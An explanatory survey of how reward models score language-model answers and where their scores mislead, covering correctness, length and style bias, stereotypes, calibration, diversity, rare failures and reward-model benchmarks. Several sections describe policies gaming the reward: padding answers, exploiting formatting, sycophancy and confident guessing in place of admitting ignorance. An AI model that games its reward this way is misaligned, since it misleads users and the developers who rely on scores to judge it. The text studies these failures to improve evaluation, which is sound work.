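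## What reward scores leave out about capability

Even a reward model that predicted people's preferences perfectly would measure only how much readers like a policy's answers. Developers also want to know the policy's capability, meaning what it can do, such as solve a problem, recall a fact or write a program that runs. Preference and capability usually go together, because people like correct answers when they can recognize them. They diverge when readers can't check an answer, or when the property being measured belongs to a whole set of answers.

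*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a judge should check first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then whether its style is pleasing. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", the reply "1+1=2" is true but worse than "Barcelona", which is wrong but responds to the question. On hard questions, people may prefer whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible, and a reward model trained on those choices will learn to score such answers higher.

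A higher score may also reflect only a change in how the model responds. Gehrmann mentions the hypothesis that reinforcement learning mainly makes this kind of change and adds little knowledge, so that even a perfect reward model couldn't fill a gap left by earlier training. He also notes that training on problems with checkable answers can produce reasoning skills, so the hypothesis can't be a complete account. The reward score alone doesn't show whether a model has become more capable or only responds differently.

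### The absolute level

The zero of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so an average of 1.6 could come from a policy that solves 10 percent of its problems or one that solves 90 percent. Ranking the answers doesn't show whether any are correct, because if all 32 of a policy's answers to a problem are wrong, the reward model still ranks one of them first.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a test of reward models. One part of PPE has 32 answers to each problem, all from the same language model. Frick and colleagues left out every problem on which all 32 were right or all were wrong, because no reward model could pick a better answer there. But those problems are the most informative about how strong the language model is. Frick and colleagues also rescaled the scores for each problem to run from 0 to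 1 before testing how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, so the top answer gets a 1 whether or not it is correct.

A developer can estimate a model's absolute capability by using the reward model to score its answers to some problems with known solutions. If 40 percent of the answers that score around 1 are correct, and 70 percent of those that score around 2, the developer can use the scores to roughly estimate a pass rate. The developer needs to recheck this conversion as the policy changes, as with any other correction to a reward score.

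Comparing every checkpoint with one fixed set of answers gives a win rate, which is easier to interpret than a raw score. But a 70 percent win rate against poor answers is weak evidence of capability, and neither measure gives a pass rate without ground truth.

### Right and wrong answers

For the correctness part of PPE, Frick and colleagues used 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks with automatic checks. They drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer from the same language model, so the reward model couldn't succeed by recognizing the style of a stronger one. The table shows how often some of the scorers preferred the right answer, in percent.

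| Scorer | General knowledge | Mathematics | Science | Code | Following instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 64 |
| ArmoRM | 66 | 71 | 57 | 54 | 58 | 61 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70 | 65 | 57 | 49 | 63 | 61 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67 | 73 | 55 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54 | 63 | 53 | 59 | 54 | 56 |
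| Verbosity alone | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 | 46 |

Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. No reward model did better than 59 percent on graduate-level science questions, and on code, InternLM2-7B-Reward scored the wrong program higher more often than the right one. A scorer based only on verbosity (last row) was right on just 31 percent of the code pairs, so the wrong programs usually came in the longer answers. A reward model that favors longer answers would do badly on such pairs, which may help explain the code result.

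JudgeBench uses a similar method on harder material. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave 350 pairs of right and wrong answers, on which five leading reward models scored between 59 and 64 percent. Four of the five got exactly half of the 42 coding pairs right, but with so few pairs, chance could easily move such a result by 8 points.

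Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored highest of the five reward models on JudgeBench, at 64 percent, but lowest of the nine in Frick and colleagues' main results. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model that recognizes correct answers on one set of problems will do so on another.

Since then, models that reason at length before they give a verdict have done much better. In results that Tan and colleagues added later, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 81 percent at its highest effort and got every coding pair right. GPT-4o scored 51 percent with a simple prompt, which is better than guessing, although Tan and colleagues say otherwise. They showed each pair to the LLM judges twice, in both orders, and counted an inconsistent verdict as wrong, so a judge that guessed afresh each time would have scored only 25 percent. Reward models score each answer separately, so guessing would give them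 50 percent.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trained reward models that write out their reasoning, and rewarded them for both correct verdicts and reasons consistent with human ones. This improved the JudgeBench results of both models tested by more than 7 percent. Training on verdicts alone had not taught the models to recognize correct code reliably. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the models gave verdicts that contradicted their own reasoning.

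A better scorer can recover only some of the information about capability that reward scores leave out. Tan and colleagues found that a language model's accuracy as a judge closely followed its accuracy at solving the same problems. GPT-4o solved 55 percent of the problems and judged 57 percent of the answer pairs correctly. It was much better at judging mathematics than at solving it, but better at solving coding problems than at judging solutions to them. A scorer that can't solve a problem may therefore have trouble recognizing when the policy has solved it. For problems beyond the scorer's ability, the developer needs an answer key, a program that runs tests, or an expert to check the policy's answers.

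Gehrmann reports that metrics and LLM judges still do better with a reference answer than without one. Even with a reference, a correct final answer can rest on faulty steps, so the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends separately measuring how well a process reward model finds them.

### Whether a summary matches its source

A correct summary must not add anything that the original article doesn't support. Gehrmann tested how well LLM judges can check this, using SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements about summaries in several languages. He gave the judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same instructions as the human raters and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on 7,793 summaries. Their verdicts correlated with the human ones at between 0.42 and 0.50. A dedicated metric, made by fine-tuning the older open model mT5-XXL on SEAHORSE's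 training data, reached 0.59.

By the formula for the value of a human label, a correlation of 0.59 makes each label worth about 1.5 labels used alone, and 0.50 makes it worth 1.3. The metric is therefore more useful here than a leading reasoning model, and far cheaper to run.

The metric may have partly learned the habits of these particular raters. The LLM judges matched the human verdict 70 to 74 percent of the time, about as often as two human raters agreed with each other (73 percent). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89 percent of the summaries, so they seem to share a standard that differs somewhat from the raters'. Gehrmann acknowledges that flaws in the annotations could have lowered the judges' results, and he mentions another study in which LLM judges did better than dedicated metrics on similar tasks.

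A developer who wants to track factual support can still learn from a scorer trained to judge only that. It measures support separately, whereas a general helpfulness score mixes support with everything else that readers like. The ground truth comes from the human judgements used to train the scorer.

### Length and style

According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found in 2024 that reward models learn to give longer answers higher scores because longer answers are more common among those that people choose. A policy can then raise its score by adding words without adding information.

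RM-Bench measures how much a reward model's scores depend on style rather than correctness. Liu and colleagues wrote each right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown headings, lists and bold type. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer has the richer style in three "easy" pairs, the wrong answer has it in three "hard" pairs, and the styles match in the other three. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones.

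In the chat section, the short right answers average 40 tokens, while the wrong answers with Markdown average 489. Skywork's reward model, among the best at the time, scored the right answer higher in only 46.6 percent of the hard comparisons, compared with about 70 percent of comparisons across all nine kinds. If a checkpoint becomes more accurate and also more concise, such a reward model could easily give it a lower score than before.

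More recent reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models that it describes as trained to have no length bias, and found rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between score and length on RewardBench 2, the successor to the standard general test. A correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, since the longer answers may have been better. The paper also tried to remove the effect of length from the scores, but for one model the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

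A policy can exploit features other than length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also studies exclamation marks, bold type and the number of paragraphs. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for bias towards assertive answers, appeals to authority and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, correcting one bias can redirect the policy towards the others.

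*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that in the mathematics pairs of RewardBench, a test of reward models, the preferred answer often puts its result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the word "Answer". A reward model could choose correctly in those pairs from the formatting alone.

A developer can recover some of the information lost in an average reward score by sorting the answers to a fixed set of prompts into short and long, then averaging each group's scores separately.

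| | Average score, short answers | Average score, long answers | Share of long answers | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 1.0 | 1.6 | 40 percent | 1.24 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.9 | 1.5 | 80 percent | 1.38 |

The average reward score rose by 0.14, but short and long answers each score 0.1 less than before. The average rose only because the model writes long answers more often. This may be a real improvement if the prompts called for more detail. To find out, the developer needs either human comparisons of long and short answers with the same content, or tasks on which longer answers get no extra credit.

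### Social bias

A reward model can also prefer answers that fit a stereotype, and an average over many kinds of bias can hide this. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models on StereoSet, which gives a short context and two possible continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. Over all 2,123 pairs, a reward model from Skywork chose the continuation that went against the stereotype 49 percent of the time, which looks nearly neutral because opposite leanings cancelled out. The figure was 57 percent for race and 60 percent for religion, but 42 percent for occupations and 36 percent for gender.

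A better reward model doesn't necessarily fix this. Across 24 models with published RewardBench results, higher-ranked models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion more, with rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.52. For gender the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance but gives no sign of improvement. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype and none significantly preferred the opposite. The gains on race and religion disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models within the same family, so they seem to depend more on the base model than on rank.

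Two tests of the same bias can give different results. WinoGender's sentences differ only in whether a pronoun is male, female or neutral. ArmoRM scored the female version higher than the male one 51 percent of the time, so it appears unbiased there. But on StereoSet, its scores favored gender stereotypes more strongly than those of the other four models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely.

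Avoiding stereotypes can also make a reward model worse at its main task. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56 percent of pairs. That figure depends heavily on the prompt's wording, and fell to 13 percent when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation. Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't train any policies on these scores, so the size of the effect on a finished model is unknown.

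Reward scores leave out unequal treatment, but it is one of the easier things to measure without an answer key. A developer can give a checkpoint pairs of prompts that differ only in a name or a pronoun and compare the answers. Scoring those answers with the reward model would reintroduce that model's bias, so it is better to count something visible, such as how often the checkpoint assumes that a nurse is a woman. People still have to judge which differences are unfair, because some are appropriate, for example in medical advice.

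### Knowing when to say "I don't know"

A well-calibrated model answers only when it knows the answer and otherwise says that it doesn't know. Reward models can discourage this because they may score confident-sounding answers higher. Gehrmann and *Reward Bias Substitution* both list this bias.

Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to a correct answer, 1.2 to a confident wrong one and 0.5 to "I don't know". A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right averages 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.2, or 1.36. Since even a wrong answer scores higher than "I don't know", the policy gets more reward by guessing, however unlikely it is to be right. The table shows the effect on two checkpoints that answer the same 100 questions. The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones.

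| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Average reward | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 60 | 10 | 30 | 1.47 | 50 |
| Later checkpoint | 62 | 36 | 2 | 1.68 | 26 |

Both reward and accuracy rose, but the later checkpoint gives more than three times as many wrong answers as the earlier one. A guess raises the expected net score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

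*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that uses this net score. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. When it came out in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so newer scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

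Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. In the example above, the rate rises from 25 percent (10/40) to 95 percent (36/38).

In autumn 2026 the rate varied widely among leading models. It was 4 percent for two versions of Google's Gemini 4 (Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort). Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort answered 79 percent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12 percent wrongly. Its rate was therefore roughly 57 percent of the 21 percent it didn't get right.

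This range has little to do with how much the models know. Despite its high rate, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and net score of all the models tested. The tiny LFM3-1.7B had a rate of only 8 percent. A model can get a low rate by declining almost everything, so a developer needs to look at both the rate and the accuracy.

A developer can look for some warning signs without known answers, by counting how often each checkpoint declines or by asking the same question several times and seeing whether the answers agree. A checkpoint that gives five different dates for one battle is probably guessing, but this test won't catch one that gives the same wrong date every time. Measuring calibration properly takes questions with known answers, though not very many. If a checkpoint misses 300 of 1,000, the developer can estimate its hallucination rate to within about 6 percentage points.

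### Variety

A reward model scores each answer separately, so the average reward doesn't measure how much the answers differ from one another. A policy that gives everyone the same poem can score as well as one that writes a new poem for each reader.

Training tends to reduce variety. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty, and this magnifies small differences in score. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model scores one of them 0.3 points higher. With λ = 0.1, that answer becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely as the other, and the split goes from 50–50 to about 95–5. The average score rises, but the answers are no better, and readers now rarely see one of them.

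Loss of diversity also matters for problems with a single right answer, because a policy that tries different approaches is more likely to find one that works. Suppose one checkpoint has a 30 percent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, and a later one always solves four of them and never solves the other six. With one attempt at each problem, the earlier checkpoint solves 3 on average and the later one solves 4. With ten attempts at each, the earlier one solves 9.7 on average and the later one still solves 4. If each correct answer earns the same reward, the later checkpoint gets the higher reward score, even though the earlier one can solve more than twice as many problems given ten attempts.

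Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognize the successful one. Frick and colleagues had reward models pick the best of up to 32 answers. On a set of coding problems, many of the reward models eventually made worse picks as the number of answers grew, even though a larger group is more likely to contain a correct program. In such cases, running a test suite on the policy's varied answers can identify correct programs that the reward model misses.

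A developer can measure variety without ground truth by drawing several answers to each prompt and counting how many differ in substance. This would expose a policy like the one that answered every competition problem with the same sentence. It doesn't show whether the variety is useful, since wrong answers can be as varied as right ones. To find that out, the developer has to measure how the number of solved problems grows with the number of attempts, which again requires known answers or tests.

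### Rare failures

The average reward score can rise while the worst answers get much worse. Suppose a developer uses a safety reward model to score 1,000 answers from each of two checkpoints.

| | Average of the best 990 | Average of the worst 10 | Average of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.98 |
| Later checkpoint | 1.20 | −6.00 | 1.13 |

The later checkpoint is slightly better on 99 percent of answers, so its overall average rises despite a fall of 5 points in the worst one percent. If those ten answers give instructions for a serious crime, few developers would accept the trade. The drop is visible in the scores, and the developer only has to report the average of the worst one percent alongside the overall average. Llama 2's developers also looked at the whole distribution, and saw the most unsafe answers disappear as they added safety data.

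The worst one percent of 200 answers is only two answers, so this figure is very noisy on a small set of prompts. But reward models can score far more answers than human raters can, so a developer can score 100,000 answers and have people read the 1,000 with the lowest scores.

This works only for failures that the reward model scores low. If it gave the ten dangerous answers a score of 1.5 because they were polite and well organized, the later checkpoint's average would be 1.20 and its lowest scores would give no cause for concern. The dangerous answers would be among the highest-scoring ones, so a review of the lowest scores would miss them. Finding them takes a check that doesn't depend on the reward model. For example, experts could review answers to prompts chosen to provoke that kind of failure, including some answers with high scores.

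## Does testing a reward model show that it can be trusted as a judge?

A developer could also test the reward model before training the language model, by having it score answers of known quality. If it ranked enough of them correctly, the developer would trust its scores from then on. This test would need labels only once, whereas correcting the scores takes new labels for every checkpoint.

Whether a good test result justifies trusting a reward model depends on how the developer uses it. A reward model can pick the best of several answers, supply the reward in training, or rank whole models by their average scores. Tracking progress means ranking whole models, since each checkpoint is a model. But most tests measure how well a reward model ranks single answers, and researchers have mainly compared the results with how well it works for picking answers and for training.

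### How the tests work

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used test. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the right one highest, so guessing gives 25 percent instead of the original's 50. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original. The six domains are factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u") and questions with several right answers. For a question in the last domain, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", the reward model should score every right answer above every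 wrong one, by a margin larger than the differences among the right answers' scores. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" could teach a policy to answer "red" almost every time.

About 70 percent of the prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Earlier tests mostly reused prompts from benchmarks for language models. A reward model that saw those prompts in training may do well both on the test and at picking answers on the benchmark they came from, so the two results will agree even if it judges new prompts poorly. To guard against this, Malik and colleagues also checked that their prompts didn't overlap with twenty widely used benchmarks.

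The average over the domains can hide large differences. The top reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 percent, but scored 98.4 on staying on topic and only 66.3 on precise instructions. Training data also affects which objectives a reward model judges well. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model on two sets of comparisons. Training on one set gave 88.0 percent on safety and 62.9 on factual accuracy, while training on the other gave 81.1 on safety and 74.3 on factual accuracy. A developer who tracks several objectives therefore needs a separate test result for each.

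### Predicting best-of-n

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it picks the best answer from a set. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven benchmarks. The correlation between a model's score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. Scores on the mathematics part of the test predicted the quality of picks in mathematics and coding especially well.

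All the answers came from one fairly weak model, an early stage of Tulu 3 8B. The team tried stronger models, but more of their 16 answers were right, so it mattered less which one the reward model picked. The result is therefore solid for models that often make mistakes but less certain for those that seldom do.

### Predicting the results of training

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same early Tulu model by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table shows five of the 17 runs.

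| Reward model built on | Comparisons used | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest test score improved the policy by 0.4 points, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by 6.1. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to which model each reward model started from. The reward models that trained the policy well started from the same Tulu model as the policy or from a later version of it. Sharing a base model, as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B do, wasn't enough. It also helped if the reward model's training prompts resembled those used to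 train the policy.

Across all 17 runs, the published scores give a correlation of 0.72 between RewardBench 2 scores and the trained policies' results. Excluding the three reward models that the team deliberately spoiled with reversed labels, the correlation is −0.72, because the reward models built on Llama had the highest test scores but produced some of the worst policies. For best-of-16, the same exclusion lowers the correlation only from 0.92 to 0.66. The nine sound reward models with the right lineage and prompts scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on the test, but their policies finished within 1.2 points of one another. The test can therefore rule out a very bad reward model, but it helps little in choosing among decent ones for training.

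These figures also come from the best checkpoint of each run, which the team identified using benchmarks. They don't show whether a developer relying on the reward scores would have chosen the same checkpoint.

Frick and colleagues had people judge policies trained with nine different reward models. The team used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the answer that each reward model scored highest with another answer to the same prompt. They trained one policy on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimization and entered the policies anonymously in Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

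The untrained model got a rating of 1178. The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, reached 1216. But four of the nine policies finished between 1172 and 1176, so training on those reward models' choices had produced no improvement that users noticed. The best policy finished 44 points above the worst, which means that users would prefer it to the worst about 56 percent of the time.

Accuracy on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with these ratings. The best predictor was accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their own test. A reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average score did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. The 0.77 is probably too high, because the test votes and the final votes came from the same website and the team compared many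 measures on the same nine reward models.

Two of the reward models that didn't improve the policies trained with them came from Skywork, and they later scored 73 and 76 percent on RewardBench 2. One was built on Llama 3.1 8B, like the policy, so a difference in base model can't fully explain the lack of improvement.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three tests. They scored 74.1 and 74.7 percent, respectively, on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons; 87.9 and 88.5 percent on a version of RewardBench 2 with pairs of answers; and 65.2 and 65.1 percent on Frick and colleagues' human votes.

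Lai and colleagues then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward was +1 if the reward model preferred the policy's answer to a fixed reference answer and −1 if not. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside benchmarks the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen progress in both runs, and the accuracy tests did not show which reward to distrust.

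A reward model can choose the better reply for the wrong reason. For example, if someone writes that a presentation went terribly, a reward model might correctly prefer the more sympathetic of two replies, but only because it has a bulleted list. A policy trained on that choice may learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy. Lai and colleagues compared each reward model's reasons with reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's reasons did not match the reference in 59 percent of its correct choices, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. If only correct choices with matching reasons count, RRM-32B scores 30.6 percent and Qwen3-14B scores 44.5 percent.

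On HelpSteer3, ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.366 with the results of training, and the stricter score at 0.947. But these figures come from only seven reward models, and RRM-32B accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 and 0.90 respectively. Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference reasons and also judged the matches, and people checked only 53 of its judgements. The method also can't be used on a reward model that outputs only a number.

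This study measured success by the average score on eight benchmarks, which hid some losses. One reward model, trained only to make correct choices, raised the policy's average from 53.9 to 57.6. The policy's score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark with an LLM judge, doubled from 26.5 to 53.1, but its score on AIME 2025 fell from 67.6 to 58.3.

### Errors that help and errors that harm

A reward model can also have poor ranking accuracy and still train a policy well, because some of its errors do no damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this for a simplified policy with a single prompt. If the answers have nothing in common that the policy could learn from, training pushes each one up or down as follows:

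push = probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1 percent of the time, a mediocre one 30 percent and a poor one 69 percent. With the true rewards in the table, its average reward is 0.16. The last column shows the effect of a reward model wrongly giving the mediocre answer a zero.

| Answer | True reward | Probability | Push with true rewards | Push with the error |
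|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | 0.01 | +0.0084 | +0.0099 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.30 | +0.1020 | −0.0030 |
| Poor | 0.0 | 0.69 | −0.1104 | −0.0069 |

With the true rewards, training pushes the policy 12 times as strongly towards the mediocre answer as towards the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start, the policy can get stuck on the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. The error helps because it makes training raise the probability of only the excellent answer.

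Some errors in a reward model's scores are harmless. If a bad answer's score is too high but still below the average for the policy's answers, training will usually make that answer less likely anyway. If the policy almost never gives an answer, its score hardly matters. A familiar harmful error is giving a bad answer the highest score. Giving a middling score to a bad but common answer is also harmful, because the policy can get stuck giving that answer.

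An error that helps training can make the reward model a worse judge. If mediocre answers score zero, a checkpoint that has replaced half of its poor answers with mediocre ones scores no higher than before. A reward model can also have a flaw that slows training but doesn't make it a worse judge. Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues in which a reward model's effect on training depended on both its accuracy and how widely its scores varied. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but by tiny margins would train a model slowly, but it would still put checkpoints in the right order.

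Shang and colleagues trained four small policies with 13 reward models and used ArmoRM as the gold model. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the policy's gain in gold reward was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. The pattern was similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2. Ordinary accuracy counts every error equally, regardless of which policy is being trained. A revised measure ignores errors where all the worse answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

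### How much the correlations conflict

The table sets the studies side by side. "Starting policies" counts the different models that the researchers trained or drew answers from.

| Study and use | Measure of the reward model | Reward models | Starting policies | Judged by | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 | 113 | 1 | 7 benchmarks | 0.87 |
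| Malik and colleagues, training | RewardBench 2 | 17 | 1 | 9 benchmarks | 0.72, or −0.72 without the 3 spoiled models |
| Frick and colleagues, training | Their own test | 9 | 1 | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
| Lai and colleagues, training | Accuracy on three tests | 7 | 1 | 8 benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Lai and colleagues, training | Accuracy with matching reasons | 7 | 1 | 8 benchmarks | 0.92 to 0.96 |
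| Shang and colleagues, training | Ranking accuracy | 13 | 4 | ArmoRM | Below 0.4, some negative |

The figures conflict less than they seem to. The correlation of 0.77 comes from nine reward models and has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. The correlation of 0.366 comes from seven and has an interval of about −0.53 to 0.88, so the two results are compatible. The figure of 0.87 for best-of-16 is much more precise, although many of the 113 reward models behind it are closely related and so aren't fully independent evidence.

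Only Shang and colleagues varied the starting policy, and accuracy correlated weakly with training results for all four policies they tried. This is the best evidence that accuracy doesn't predict training results in general, but they measured success with another reward model. Frick and colleagues used human votes, the most convincing measure, but they tested only one policy and used a training method in which the policy can't search for new ways to exploit the reward.

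### Ranking whole models

A reward model can predict individual votes badly and still rank models well. Frick and colleagues used reward models to score the answers in their 16,038 votes, then used the scores to rank the 20 models that wrote the answers. The table compares these rankings with the ratings of the policies the researchers trained.

| Reward model | Single votes predicted, percent | Rank correlation over 20 models | Rating of the trained policy |
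|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 0.88 | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 0.76 | 1204 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6 | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 0.69 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.95 | 1173 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was the worst of these at predicting votes and the best at ranking models, but the policy trained with it was no better than the untrained one. Frick and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a reward model ranked the 20 models and how well a policy trained with it performed. A developer therefore can't use success in training as evidence that a reward model will rank checkpoints well.

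Each model took part in about 1,600 votes, and averaging over that many votes evens out random errors but not biases. A scorer based only on length predicted 59.8 percent of the votes, more than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did, but its rank correlation was only 0.34 because it consistently favoured the same models that wrote long answers.

*JuStRank* (2024) was the first large benchmark of judges for ranking systems, with 1.5 million scores from LLM judges and reward models. It measures judges' bias for or against particular systems and their decisiveness, which is the tendency to exaggerate the gap between strong and weak systems. If people prefer one model to another 60 percent of the time and a judge prefers it 75 percent of the time, the judge is decisive but still gets the order right. Bias is more dangerous because it can reverse the order.

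A reward model's lineage is one source of such bias. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and those built on Qwen or Tulu likewise favored answers from their own families. Shared lineage helped in training, but it makes a reward model a poor judge between models from its own family and those from other companies. Checkpoints from one run are all related to the reward model in the same way, so much of this bias should cancel when they are compared with each other.

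Newer tests have LLM judges compare models that are closer in strength. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges to rank 20 strong models on 100 prompts, then compared the rankings with human votes. Most judges had rank correlations between 0.67 and 0.78, but the intervals were as wide as 0.29 to 0.92. Among three Qwen judges, the larger ones agreed more often with individual human votes, but the smallest had the highest rank correlation.

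The study also included Skywork-Critic-70B because it was the best fine-tuned judge on JudgeBench, which tests judges on pairs of right and wrong answers. The model came last on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Being good at recognizing correct answers to hard questions evidently didn't make it good at predicting what users like.

Lushtaku and colleagues also used a judge's verdicts to estimate the models' Arena ratings, with an average error of 54 points. They consider this accurate enough to help developers who can't afford human votes. But Frick and colleagues' nine policies were only 44 points apart from best to worst, so estimates with that much error would be of little use for choosing among them.

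Han and Kim set a pass mark before they ran their study, which is close to what certifying a judge would require. The median judge had to reach a Kendall's tau of 0.8 with the human ranking. It reached 0.67, although two of the five judges passed. A majority vote of all five got 0.78, below the mark and worse than the best single judges. Passing in general chat also wouldn't show that a judge can be trusted on specialized work. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, found that rank correlations between LLM judges and human panels were typically 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often reordered the models.

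In the most relevant test, the developer would have people rate answers from each saved checkpoint of an earlier run, then check whether the reward scores rank the checkpoints in the same order. Lai and colleagues' two runs amount to a small test of this kind, with benchmarks instead of human ratings, and one of the two reward models failed.

### Why a test result expires

Even a test on an earlier run measures accuracy on old answers, while the policy keeps producing new ones. Some mistakes are also easier to spot than others. When Malik and colleagues built the factual part of RewardBench 2, reward models caught errors more easily if a model had been told to insert them than if models had made them unprompted. If training removes a policy's obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones are harder to judge.

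Suppose a reward model ranks 95 percent of pairs correctly when the mistake is obvious and 60 percent when it is subtle. On a test where 70 percent of the mistakes are obvious, it scores 84.5 percent. If only 10 percent of a later checkpoint's mistakes are obvious, the accuracy of the unchanged reward model falls to 63.5 percent.

Training also pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model overrates. In Shang and colleagues' theory, errors on very rare answers are guaranteed to be benign only for a limited time. For the guarantee to hold, the initial probability of those answers must be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. An error that made no difference in the test can therefore matter a thousand training steps later.

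Small reward models probably become less accurate sooner when a policy is optimized against them. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, policies could be optimized further against larger reward models before the gold reward fell. Two reward models of different sizes that start out equally accurate may therefore not stay equally accurate.

A test can also become less useful when developers tune their reward models to it. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the old version. Frick and colleagues' test can reduce this problem by using fresh votes from Chatbot Arena, but those votes are still about other models' answers.

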